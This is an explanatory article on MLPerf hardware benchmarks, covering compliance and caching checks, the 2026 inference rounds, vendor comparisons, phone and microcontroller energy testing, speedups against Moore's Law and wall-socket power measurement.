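In an ordinary timed run, the load generator discards the answers to save processing, so a system could in principle return accurate answers in the accuracy run and nonsense in the timed one. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* lists the files submitters must provide to rule this out. For each compliance test, submitters make another timed run, and a script compares its speed with the original result.

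One test, TEST01, also checks the answers. The load generator keeps a random selection of answers during a timed run, and the script compares them with those from the accuracy run. The two sets may not match exactly, because parallel chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. If they don't, the submitter can instead show that both sets are about equally accurate.

Another danger is caching, which means storing an answer and returning it when the same input comes up again. The image classification test keeps 1,024 images in memory and draws at least 24,576 samples from them offline, so each image comes up at least 24 times on average. The rules ban caching because real users rarely send identical inputs so often. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a test for caching that compares a system's speed on unique inputs with its speed on repeated ones. A system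 that is much faster on the repeated inputs is probably storing answers.

These tests catch some specific shortcuts, and rival submitters have to find the rest by reading the code. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates a result after publication and records the change in a public log.

### The April 2026 round, v6.0

MLCommons published v6.0 on 1 April 2026. Five of the eleven datacenter tests were new or updated, and Frank Han, a co-chair of the working group, called it "the most significant revision" the suite had ever had, according to Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The changes to the datacenter suite were:

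- GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI
- Qwen3-VL 235B, the suite's first model to take both images and text, which sorts products from the catalogue of the shopping platform Shopify
- Wan 2.2, which makes videos from text
- DLRMv3, a recommendation model built on the same kind of architecture as language models, which replaced an older and smaller one
- the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1

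The edge suite gained YOLOv11, which detects objects in images. David Kanter, the founder and head of MLPerf, reported in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) that a record 24 organisations submitted results, including the Stevens Institute of Technology, a university. Llama 2 70B still received more submissions than any other test, with as many as 24.

Only NVIDIA's platform had results on every new model and scenario. Dell and the start-up MangoBoost submitted an unusual entry that combined three generations of AMD chips at sites in the United States and Korea. Together the chips served about 142,000 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B.

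### The September 2026 round, v6.1

The v6.1 round in September added two tests that involve more than one prompt and one answer. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), one tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before it answers, and the other tests AI agents on edge devices. The agent test uses trajectories of several turns, according to Daws's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (2026). Delays add up in an agent's work because each step usually has to wait for the one before it.

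The round also included the first inference results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, as a preview system. NVIDIA advertised "up to 3.7x higher throughput" than the GB300 NVL72, a rack with the same number of GPUs. That figure matches one of NVIDIA's results, for Qwen3-VL in interactive mode, where Vera Rubin handled 1,307 queries per second and the GB300 handled 349. On the same model, Vera Rubin was 1.9 times as fast in server mode and 1.8 times as fast offline. On DeepSeek-R1 in interactive mode, it was 2.5 times as fast. Across these results, Vera Rubin was 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast, with the largest advantage where users want quick replies.

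*MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reported that AMD took first place on DeepSeek-R1, both offline and in server mode, with a cluster of 512 MI355X chips. NVIDIA's largest entries had 288 GPUs, and the best of them reached 2,705,130 tokens per second offline, or 9,393 per GPU. AMD could beat that total with only 5,284 tokens per second from each chip. To match NVIDIA's speed per chip, it would have needed a total of 4.8 million. The result shows that AMD can run a difficult model across a very large cluster, but not that the MI355X is the faster chip.

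### How several vendors can win the same round

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all claimed top results in v6.0. The Decoder found that they had used different models, scenarios and system sizes, so the claims could all be true.

NVIDIA emphasised DeepSeek-R1 and whole racks, or four racks together. AMD had no DeepSeek-R1 result to set against these. It compared single servers with eight chips each, and reported the speed of its MI355X as a percentage of the speed of NVIDIA's chips:

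| Test | Compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 115% | 82% |

AMD could fairly claim to beat the B200 in three of the five rows, and NVIDIA could fairly claim that the B300 beats AMD in four. This is the most useful comparison either company offered, because the model, scenario and number of chips are the same within each row. It still leaves out the rack-scale systems that do well in interactive mode.

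Intel competed for different customers. It submitted results for workstation graphics cards, four of which together have enough memory to run a 120-billion-parameter model. It was also the only maker of server processors to submit results for a processor working without accelerators, so there were no rival results to compare with its own.

Large totals are also easy to compare without accounting for system size. AMD announced that it had passed a million tokens per second for the first time, with up to 94 chips. It did so on two models, and on one of them, Llama 2 70B, it used 87 chips, while NVIDIA's rack of 72 GB300s reached 1.13 million. AMD's cluster sizes are unusual because it left out faulty GPUs.

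NVIDIA counts 291 MLPerf wins since 2018 across training and inference, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. That is good evidence of breadth, but a company can raise its count by entering every test, including those that few rivals enter.

MLCommons' advertising rules limit the worst abuses. A company may compare results only for the same benchmark and scenario, and must point out any difference in version, division, category or number of chips, but it can still choose which comparison to publish.

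As with training, a missing result is weak evidence about a chip. In April, an AMD representative told Kim that the company intended to submit results for DeepSeek-R1 in future, and five months later AMD led two of that model's scenarios. Google submitted v6.0 results only for NVIDIA's GPUs. It last entered one of its own TPUs in v5.0, so its current chip, Ironwood, is hard to compare with the others.

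The safest comparison for a buyer is between systems of similar size, on the model and scenario closest to the intended use. Llama 2 70B has results for the widest choice of systems, but it is a 2023 model that uses all its parameters for every token. Its results are a poor guide to performance on the mixture-of-experts models that many buyers now want to run, and fewer vendors have published results for those.

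## Phones and microcontrollers: speed on small devices, and why only one of the two has energy results

Energy matters more on small devices than on servers, because many small devices run on batteries. MLPerf tests phones in its Mobile suite and microcontrollers in its Tiny suite. A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on one chip, like those that detect wake words in household gadgets. Tiny has had an optional energy test since its first round in 2021. Mobile is older and still reports only speed and accuracy.

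### How the phone benchmark works

MLPerf Mobile is an app. Anyone can install it, press a button and see how fast the phone runs each model. Official results come from companies, mostly chip makers, which hand over the app's unedited logs and their code. Reddi, Kanter and colleagues (2020), in *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark*, describe the first two versions. The app contains MLPerf's load generator and uses two of its scenarios: single stream for every task, and offline for image classification. These were the tasks in v1.0, the second version:

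| Task | Model | Parameters | Accuracy required, as a share of the full-precision model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | MobileNetEdgeTPU | 4 million | 98% |
| Object detection | MobileDet-SSD | 4 million | 95% |
| Labelling each pixel of an image | DeepLab v3+ | 2 million | 97% |
| Answering questions about a text | MobileBERT | 25 million | 93% |

The test conditions are meant to resemble ordinary use. The phone runs on its battery in a room at 20 to 25 °C, and the phone model must be on sale before MLCommons publishes the result. The app can pause for up to five minutes between tests to let the chip cool. An independent auditor then installs the submitter's version of the app on a phone in its factory state and repeats the tests. The result is valid if the auditor's figures are within 5% of the submitted ones.

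### The same phone at different speeds

A phone's main chip contains several processors that can run a neural network: the general-purpose processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU) and usually a neural processing unit (NPU) built for the purpose. App developers can use them through the chip maker's own software or through NNAPI, a general Android interface that works well only if the chip maker has written good drivers for it.

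MLPerf Mobile lets each chip maker plug its own software into the app. On MediaTek's Dimensity 1100, classifying an image took 2.48 milliseconds through NNAPI and 2.23 through MediaTek's software, a difference of 10%. For labelling pixels, the difference was under 3%. Reddi and colleagues cite a much larger difference in one case, where faulty support made NNAPI seven times slower. Phone makers use the chip makers' software for built-in apps such as the camera, so an MLPerf score is a fair guide to how fast those apps run. An independent developer's app, written once for all Android phones, may run more slowly than the score suggests.

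Software also accounted for much of the early progress. In the six months between the first two versions, delays fell by about half on average. Samsung's chips improved most, labelling pixels 12.7 times faster. Reddi and colleagues attribute a factor of just over two to the new hardware and six to software.

In the first round, MediaTek's chip was fastest at object detection and labelling pixels, and Samsung's was fastest at image classification and answering questions. The three phone chips ran the image tasks in 8-bit arithmetic, mostly on their dedicated AI hardware. Most AI hardware of the time handled language models poorly, so all three switched to the GPU and 16-bit arithmetic for answering questions, which uses more power. The app shows which processor a test used but not how much energy it took.

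### Language models on phones

MLCommons has since replaced or added to most of these tasks. According to MLCommons, v4.0 introduced a new image classifier, MobileNetV4, which raised accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 76% to 83%. By the time the app reached the Google Play store, its tests also included enlarging images and generating them from text.

The June 2026 version, v6.0, added tests of language models on Android phones. MLCommons (2026) chose three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models answer prompts from TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge exam, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Any phone with enough memory can run the tests on its CPU. At launch, only the 8-billion-parameter model on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 could use an NPU. A Snapdragon phone's lead on that test might therefore show only that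 the app supported its NPU first.

MLCommons announced no power test with v6.0. The lack of power measurements matters more for language models, because writing a long answer can keep the chip busy much longer than classifying a photograph.

### Why phones have no power result

Tschand and colleagues give several reasons for leaving phones out of MLPerf Power. One is that a phone's screen, radios and other parts unrelated to the model, such as sensors, also draw power, and the amount can change from one minute to the next. If the phone searches for a signal during a test, a meter on the whole phone adds that energy to the model's.

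The battery also makes a phone's energy use hard to measure. Engineers can put a meter between a server and the wall socket, but a phone normally runs unplugged. Connecting it to an outside supply changes how it operates, and if the battery charges during the test, the meter also counts the charging energy.

Heat complicates the measurement further. A phone's chip slows down when it gets too hot, which also changes its power. The energy per answer could then depend on how long the test lasted, how warm the room was and what the phone had been doing beforehand. Mobile's cooling breaks and temperature limits reduce this problem for speed, but they also mean the scores are for a fairly cool phone.

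The MLPerf Power group ran trials with direct-current analysers, which measure the current a device draws at battery-like voltages. The trials did not lead to a standard method, and Tschand and colleagues list measuring phone power as a future goal. When MLCommons (2025) presented their work, it listed mobile devices among the systems MLPerf Power is designed for, which could suggest that phone results already existed. Other benchmarks do not clearly provide phone energy results either. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs language models on real phones and lists speed, delay and memory use as its measures.

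A rough upper limit is possible without a meter. Reddi and colleagues note that most smartphone chips are designed for at most 3 watts of heat. If the Dimensity 1100 stayed within that limit, classifying one image would take at most:

3 watts × 0.00223 seconds ≈ 0.0067 joules

This is a poor substitute for a measurement. The limit describes how much heat the phone can get rid of over time, so the chip may draw far less power than that, or briefly more. Two chips with the same limit and the same speed could differ several-fold in energy use. The figure also leaves out the rest of the phone, and under MLPerf's rules a company could not advertise efficiency calculated this way.

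Stricter rules could probably solve part of the problem by having submitters switch off the radios, fix the screen's brightness and subtract the phone's idle power. The battery is harder, because replacing it with a metered supply means opening the phone, which conflicts with Mobile's principle that anyone should be able to repeat a result on a phone bought in a shop.

### Measuring energy on a microcontroller

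Tiny's four original tests are recognising spoken keywords, detecting whether a person is in a picture, sorting small images into ten classes and detecting a faulty machine by its sound. The models take up 52.5 to 325 kilobytes. For a speed result, the microcontroller runs a model for at least ten seconds and at least ten times on each of five different inputs, and the median is the score. The energy test follows the same procedure and also measures the energy used per inference, in microjoules (millionths of a joule).

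Speed alone can be a misleading guide to energy use when comparing microcontrollers. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) compares several microcontrollers and finds that each draws nearly constant power while running a model. On any one chip, a model that takes twice as long therefore uses about twice the energy. But of the three chips whose power the researchers could measure, the fastest used the most energy per inference, and a slower chip with a low clock speed did the most work per watt.

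The energy test needs more equipment than the speed test, in which the microcontroller simply plugs into a PC. Until v1.3, submitters used software from EEMBC, the Embedded Microprocessor Benchmark Consortium. Tschand and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. An energy monitor supplies the board with power and records the voltage and current.
2. The PC sends a command to run a set number of inferences. It goes first to an Arduino, a hobbyist's circuit board that acts as a go-between, and then through level shifters, small circuits that convert the Arduino's 5-volt signals to the board's lower voltage.
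3. The microcontroller changes the voltage on one of its pins when it starts and again when it finishes, and the monitor records both moments.
4. The PC adds up the energy used between the two signals and divides it by the number of inferences.

The go-between is there to prevent parasitic powering, in which current leaks into the board through its data wires. The energy monitor would not measure that current, so the chip would appear to use less energy than it did. A leak of one milliamp at 3 volts is 3 milliwatts, which is negligible on a server but more than half of the 5.64 milliwatts drawn by the lowest-power system in the MLPerf Power data.

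For the same reason, only one supply may power the board during the test. Otherwise, according to EEMBC's rules for a similar benchmark, stray current paths "would artificially reduce power". *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* also rules out batteries, energy harvesters and supercapacitors. A supercapacitor could charge before the timed period and discharge during it. The level shifters draw power from a separate, unmetered output because they belong to the test equipment and would not be in a finished product.

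### What the energy figure covers

Microcontrollers are usually tested on development boards, which carry extra parts, such as sensors and debugging hardware, that draw power and would worsen the score. EEMBC's guide to the test lets submitters disconnect these parts by removing jumpers, unsoldering connections or even cutting the board's copper tracks. Tiny therefore avoids the problem that kept Mobile from having energy results, which is that a phone's radios and screen also draw power but are part of the product.

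The result therefore covers little more than the chip. An energy figure from Tiny would not include the energy used by a smart doorbell's camera, for example. The four original tests also leave out preparing the input, such as turning raw sound into the model's input features. The benchmark's designers considered this a small part of the computation in keyword spotting.

Submitters can also choose the voltage. A lower voltage usually saves energy but may force the chip to run more slowly. The energy run also records inferences per second, so readers can see how much speed the submitter gave up.

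Tschand and colleagues found that energy efficiency in Tiny's image classification test improved more than 1,000-fold over the suite's early versions, and between 79-fold and 596-fold in the other three tests. Some of that improvement may come from changes in who took part rather than from better chips, since the first round had only five entries. Progress levelled off over the last three versions they examined.

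### From energy per inference to average power

A device that waits for a sound or a movement spends most of its time in standby. Its duty cycle is the share of time it is active, and Tschand and colleagues report that this is often below 5%. Average power is:

average power = duty cycle × active power + (1 − duty cycle) × standby power

For the 5.64-milliwatt system at a duty cycle of 5%, with no standby draw:

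0.05 × 5.64 = 0.282 milliwatts

A small battery storing 0.7 watt-hours would run it for about 100 days. This assumes that the chip uses no energy in standby or to wake up, which no real chip achieves. If it drew 0.1 milliwatts in standby, average power would rise by a third to 0.377 milliwatts, and the battery would last about 77 days. At a duty cycle of 2%, standby would account for nearly half of the energy used.

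Energy per inference includes none of this. Two chips with the same score could have very different battery lives if one draws less power while asleep. MLCommons acknowledged that the earlier energy tests did not reflect this kind of use and added a streaming test in v1.3 (September 2025).

In the streaming test, the device processes a 20-minute recording of speech, music and traffic in which the word "Marvin" occurs 50 times. A detection counts if it comes within a second of the end of the word. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* sets a limit of eight misses and eight false alarms. One pin signals when the processor is busy, which gives the duty cycle, and a monitor measures the device's power. The device also has to take in the sound and prepare it for the model. The test comes much closer to showing how long a battery would last in practice, but it leaves out a microphone's power because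 the recording reaches the device as data.

The chip maker Syntiant (2025) reported a duty cycle of about 2% for its NDP120 and the lowest energy per inference in the streaming test. It had few rivals, since only four organisations submitted to v1.3.

Many submitters skip the energy test, even in a suite designed around low power. MLCommons (2022) reported energy measurements for 39 of 59 results in v1.0. The next round had 159 results but only 41 power measurements, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2023). The count fell to 18 of 91 in v1.2, and MLCommons (2025) put it at 27 of 70 in v1.3.

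## Speedups since 2018 compared with Moore's Law

Since MLPerf's first training results in December 2018, published training times have improved much faster than Moore's Law would suggest. But Moore's Law is about the number of transistors on a chip, and training time also depends on how many chips a company uses, how good its software is and how precisely the chips do their arithmetic.

### A trend in transistor counts

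Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's logic and memory. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. For a chip with N transistors today, the trend gives:

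transistors after t years = N × 2^(t ÷ 2)

Moore's Law describes a trend in manufacturing and its costs, not speed. Speed and transistor counts rose together for decades because smaller transistors switched faster and needed less power, so chip makers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. The popular version of the law, in which performance doubles every 18 months, dates from that period and was put forward by another Intel executive, David House. In the mid-2000s, power stopped falling in step with transistor size, and clock speeds levelled off. Since then, extra transistors have mainly helped programs that can use many of them at once. Neural networks can do this because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and those multiplications split easily into independent pieces.

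The chips in MLPerf have roughly kept to Moore's trend. By NVIDIA's counts, its V100 (2017) has 21.1 billion transistors, its H100 (2022) has 80 billion and its B200 (2024) has 208 billion. The count rose 9.9-fold in the seven years from the V100 to the B200, compared with 11.3-fold if it had doubled every two years. The B200 reaches its total by combining two large pieces of silicon in one package, which some might count as two chips.

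### The 32-fold figure

Tschand and colleagues write that performance on MLPerf Training has risen 32-fold since its debut in 2018, and that this growth surpasses Moore's Law. They credit hardware, algorithms and software together. The passage with the figure names neither the tests nor the last round it covers. The latest Training round before their 2024 paper was v4.0, in June of that year, so the period is probably 5.5 years. Over that time:

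Moore's Law: 2^(5.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 6.7

MLPerf: 32 = 2^5, or one doubling every 5.5 ÷ 5 = 1.1 years

Training speed grew several times more than Moore's Law predicts for transistor counts, even if the figure stopped a year earlier. In that case, Moore's Law would predict a 4.8-fold increase, and MLPerf's doubling time would be 0.9 years.

The gap is wider if the comparison uses the transistor counts of the chips that companies entered. NVIDIA's fastest systems used the V100 in the first round and the H100 generation in June 2024, and the H100 has only 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100. Something other than the added transistors must account for the remaining speedup of about eight times.

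### Where the speed comes from

For any single test, a speedup splits exactly into two parts:

speedup = growth in number of accelerators × growth in work done per accelerator-minute

Using more accelerators can account for a large part of a speedup. In the Llama 2 70B results that Tschand and colleagues examined, 64 times as many accelerators cut training time by 93%, a speedup of about 14, even though each accelerator-minute did only 22% as much useful work (64 × 0.22 ≈ 14). A company with a large enough cluster could therefore get nearly halfway to a 32-fold speedup without better chips or software. The largest training entry grew from 8,192 GPUs in v6.0 to 10,240 in v6.1.

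Individual chips have also become faster. A hardware study reproduced on the Longterm Wiki found that the peak arithmetic rate of GPUs doubles every 2.3 years, which would multiply it by 5.2 over 5.5 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubles only every 4.1 years, a factor of 2.5 over the same period. Both are slower than Moore's Law. Some of the gain in arithmetic comes from chips drawing more power. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's A100, rated at 400 watts, its H200, rated at up to 700, and other chips rated as high as 1,000.

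Using shorter numbers makes the same hardware faster. In 2018 the leading chips trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, and current ones can also use 8 or 4 bits. Each halving lets a chip fetch twice as many numbers per second and usually do about twice as many operations. In theory, going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip four times faster, but submitters rarely get the full gain, because some parts of a model need more precision and others didn't limit the speed in the first place. For Training v6.0, NVIDIA switched the calculations that route tokens to experts from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers and merged several steps, which made those routines five times faster. Together with tuning of the code that passes tokens between experts, this made overall training 5% faster.

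Faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other. According to the study on the Longterm Wiki, NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between GPUs, carries seven times as much data on the H100 as the standard PCIe 5.0 connection. More memory per chip also reduces waiting, because more of the model can fit on one GPU and less data has to travel over the links.

Software is the last part, and usually consists of many small improvements that multiply. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 went from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second on DeepSeek-V3 in three months, with no change to the chip. Four of the improvements it lists were worth about 8%, 5%, 8% and 4%:

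1.08 × 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.27

That matches the total (1,648 ÷ 1,298 ≈ 1.27) more closely than expected, because NVIDIA also moved attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, from 16 to 8 bits and gives no separate figure for the effect. The percentages are probably rounded or overlap a little.

These causes interact, so nobody can divide the 32-fold speedup neatly among them. For example, a shorter number format also reduces traffic over the links, and better software may make a bigger cluster worth using. But scale and software clearly contributed a good deal, and neither depends on transistor counts.

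### From one chip to the next

Results per chip are more comparable to Moore's Law. In Training v6.0, NVIDIA's GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast per GPU as the GB200. Both belong to the Blackwell family, and NVIDIA attributes the difference to more memory and a larger power budget. Some of it may also come from newer software, because NVIDIA's comparison uses entries from both v5.1 and v6.0.

Koparkar reported that Vera Rubin had a twofold lead per GPU over the GB300 in v6.1. This is cleaner evidence because all the results came from one round, but twofold was the best case, and no other test showed a gain above 1.6 times.

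The size of a generational gain also depends heavily on the work. In Inference v6.1, Vera Rubin's lead over the GB300 ranged from 1.8 to 3.7 times across the results described earlier. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a far larger gain for AI agents working on code, up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, but NVIDIA ran that test itself, outside MLPerf. An agent's accumulated text becomes the input to its next step, so long inputs and quick replies both matter, and the older rack does badly under these conditions. All of these figures may well be right, since they measure different work, and a long-run trend therefore depends on which tests go into it.

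### Gains on unchanged hardware

The clearest evidence about software comes from the same type of system in successive rounds. NVIDIA published these results for the GB300 NVL72 in Inference v5.1 and, six months later, v6.0:

| Test | v5.1, tokens per second per GPU | v6.0, tokens per second per GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
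| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

On DeepSeek-R1 in server mode, six months of software work brought a larger gain than a new generation of chips brought in training, even in the best case. Of the four speedups, this is the one NVIDIA advertises (as 2.7) and the least typical. Their geometric mean is 1.7, or about 1.5 without the largest. The speedup is also measured from an early starting point, because both the GB300 and the DeepSeek-R1 test were new to MLPerf in v5.1 and engineers had had little time to tune either. The v6.0 result came from the cloud company Nebius rather than from NVIDIA, which is some evidence that the improvement was not confined to NVIDIA's own laboratory.

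According to HardverFokusz.hu, NVIDIA's software brought further speedups of up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1. But on DeepSeek-R1 offline, the best total from 288 NVIDIA GPUs rose only from 2,494,310 to 2,705,130 tokens per second, or about 8%. That is roughly what one would expect as a test matures, because software mostly recovers time that the chip was wasting, and there is less of it to recover each round.

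### Does the claim survive its objections?

The most damaging objection to the 32-fold comparison is that the record times come from systems of different sizes. A best time depends partly on how large a cluster a submitter was willing to use, and it can get worse even while the technology improves, as the FLUX.1 record did in v6.0. Moore's Law counts the transistors on one chip, and buying more chips does not raise that count.

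The tests also change. None of the models in Training v6.1 existed in 2018, so any trend from then to now has to link several tests, which can inflate it. If every new test got three times faster in its first year and 1.2 times faster in its second, following one test for two years would show a 3.6-fold gain, but switching to a new test after the first year would show a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Tschand and colleagues note that newly introduced tests also improved consistently, but easy gains are most plentiful on new tests. If the 32-fold figure links tests in this way, it probably overstates the gain for a user whose job stayed the same.

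Vendors tune their systems for MLPerf, and software for the first round was immature, so part of the improvement since 2018 comes from engineers learning to use the hardware. This is a weaker objection to the results than it looks, because the gains are real for customers with similar models. Other customers should perhaps expect results nearer the bottom of the GB300 table than the top.

The claim therefore holds only in the sense that the time to train a benchmark model has fallen faster than transistor counts have risen. The chips' transistor counts have only roughly matched Moore's Law, so the faster training does not show that chips have beaten it.

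### Epoch AI's inference index

Measures from outside MLPerf avoid some of these problems but have others. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives the GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100, per chip, for running AI agents. The GB300 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 (208 billion against 80 billion) and 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic rate, so the growth factor for estimated capacity to run agents is about ten times that for either transistors or arithmetic.

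The index also isolates the effect of the links between GPUs. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GPU in a GB300 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs, has about 1.9 times the capacity of a GPU in a B300 server, which connects eight, even though both GPUs use the same silicon.

These figures are modelled for one demanding type of work, and an H100 would compare much better on short prompts that don't need fast responses. Artificial Analysis tests real machines by replaying recorded coding-agent sessions and counting how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting speed targets. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 NVL72 also has a large advantage on this test, serving up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

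Growth in the world's total capacity is a different quantity, because it includes the purchase of more chips. Li estimates a year's growth in agent capacity at 4.6-fold. Growth in arithmetic capacity, from more chips and faster arithmetic, accounts for a factor of 2.6, which leaves about 1.8 for better memory and links. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore only about 1.2 times as powerful, and most of the growth came from volume.

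### "Intelligence per watt"

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked how efficiently a local machine, such as a laptop or workstation, can answer questions correctly. They ran about a million chat and reasoning queries and divided each model's accuracy by the average power the chip drew. By this measure, the best local combination improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025:

| Year | Model | Chip | Queries answered successfully | Accuracy per watt |
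|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 1.7. MLPerf's closed division would not show the gain from better models, because submitters cannot change the model. In this respect MLPerf understates progress for users who care about correct answers, since they can switch to a better model.

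The hardware factor is somewhat doubtful. NVIDIA's data sheet for the Quadro RTX 6000 dates from March 2019, so the chips span more than five years, although the comparison nominally covers two. Laptop-class chips are also designed to draw less power than workstation cards.

Accuracy per watt, unlike MLPerf's throughput per watt, ignores speed. A chip that took a minute per answer would score as well as one that took a second at the same power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which accounts for the time each answer takes. It rose 18-fold over 16 months, according to their chart, and hardware contributed a factor of 5.9. Faster chips account for most of the difference in growth between the two measures.

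Both results count only the accelerator's power and were measured with one query at a time. Servers normally process many queries together, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that batches of 64 on cloud hardware gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as single queries. The 18-fold gain is informative about a personal assistant on a laptop, but much less so about a data centre.

### Why energy falls more slowly than time

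Energy is average power multiplied by time, so for the same job on two systems:

new energy ÷ old energy = (new power ÷ old power) ÷ speedup

A speedup cuts energy use by the same proportion only if power stays the same. Adding accelerators raises power, as it did on Llama 2 70B, where energy use rose 3.8-fold.

New chips usually use less energy per job, but the energy saving is smaller than the time saving. Suppose a chip rated at 700 watts replaces one rated at 400 and runs twice as fast, with both drawing their full rated power. The new chip draws 1.75 times the power for half the time, so the job takes 12.5% less energy. The GB300's larger power budget similarly offsets some of the energy it saves by running faster than the GB200, but outsiders can't tell how much without metered results.

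Energy per token may fall by less than a software speedup suggests, even though the hardware does not change. A GPU that is waiting for memory often draws well below its rated power, and software that keeps it busy can raise its power. NVIDIA describes its 2.77-fold speedup as coming from the same "power footprint". But if a rack went from 60% of its rated power to 90%, power would rise 1.5-fold, and energy per token would still fall, by a factor of 2.77 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.85.

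Energy efficiency can also improve more than speed. Tschand and colleagues describe a specialised chip whose speed levelled off over successive versions at about 1.5 times the original, while its energy efficiency rose fourfold. Its power draw must therefore have fallen by more than 60%, which a table of speeds would not show.

Historically, efficiency improved faster than transistor counts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite an estimate that computing per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009. The efficiency of large AI systems appears to have grown more slowly in recent years. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year from 2019 to 2025 while their power needs doubled each year, so performance per watt rose by about 25% a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while its data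 centre power capacity tripled each year, which implies that computing per watt rose by about 33% a year. Both figures leave out much of what better software and links between chips add to useful output, but most of the extra computing came with extra electricity use.

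## Inference energy: measuring a server at the wall

A chip's rated power is a poor guide to the power a whole server draws while running a model, so MLPerf Inference lets submitters measure it directly. Since v1.0, in April 2021, they have been able to connect a meter between the wall socket and the server and record power during the same run that produces the speed result. MLCommons developed the method with SPEC, the industry body for server benchmarks, which already had a power test for ordinary servers, SPECpower_ssj2008.

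### The equipment

The meter is a power analyser, which records voltage, current and power about once a second. All of the server's electricity passes through it. MLCommons' setup guide, *Power Measurement*, gives a price of about $3,000 for a new single-channel model from Yokogawa, the make most submitters have used.

A second computer, the director, controls the analyser. It can be an ordinary PC, and it runs PTDaemon, a SPEC program that sends commands to the analyser and logs the readings. Analysers from different makers need different commands, and SPEC (2012) designed PTDaemon to handle these differences so that a benchmark can work with any supported model. Lange, in *Updated PTDaemon Interface Meets Today’s Industry Needs*, explains that a separate computer does this work because recording power on the server itself could disturb the workload.

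The method also takes much from SPECpower, whose rules (SPEC, 2022) require an analyser between the socket and the server, at least one reading per second, calibration within the past year and an overall uncertainty of 1% or better. MLPerf's software also sets 1% uncertainty as the limit for a valid reading. A 1% lead in measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence that one server is more efficient than another.

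MLCommons publishes its own part of the power software, but PTDaemon is proprietary. A company must join MLCommons and sign a licence to use PTDaemon, so outsiders can read most of the code but cannot repeat an official measurement with the official tools.

### A measured run, step by step

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference v2.0* (2022) contains the power rules for that round. Together with the setup guide, it describes this procedure:

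1. The submitter connects the server to the socket through the analyser, and the analyser to the director. As in Tiny's energy test, there must be no battery between the socket and the server's power supplies.
2. The server and the director synchronise their clocks over the network.
3. The director lets the analyser choose its own voltage and current ranges while the server runs the full speed test. This is the ranging run, and its purpose is to find the highest voltage and current.
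4. The director fixes the ranges to suit those peaks, and the server runs the whole test again. The speed and power results both come from this second run.
5. MLPerf's load generator notes when the timed part of the run starts and ends. The software averages only the power readings between those two moments.
6. The director sends the power logs to the server, and the submitter uploads them with the speed logs.

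The clocks need to agree because the start and end times come from one computer and the power readings from another. Suppose the clocks are ten seconds apart in a ten-minute run, and the server draws a third as much power when idle as during the run. The average would include ten seconds of idling and come out about 1% too low, an error as large as the permitted uncertainty.

Tschand and colleagues give 60 seconds as the minimum duration for power data, and a shorter workload must repeat to reach it. Inference runs usually last much longer. Cutress (2021), in *MLPerf Inference v1.0*, reports that v1.0 introduced a ten-minute minimum so that the test measures a steady state. At one reading per second, a ten-minute run gives about 600 readings.

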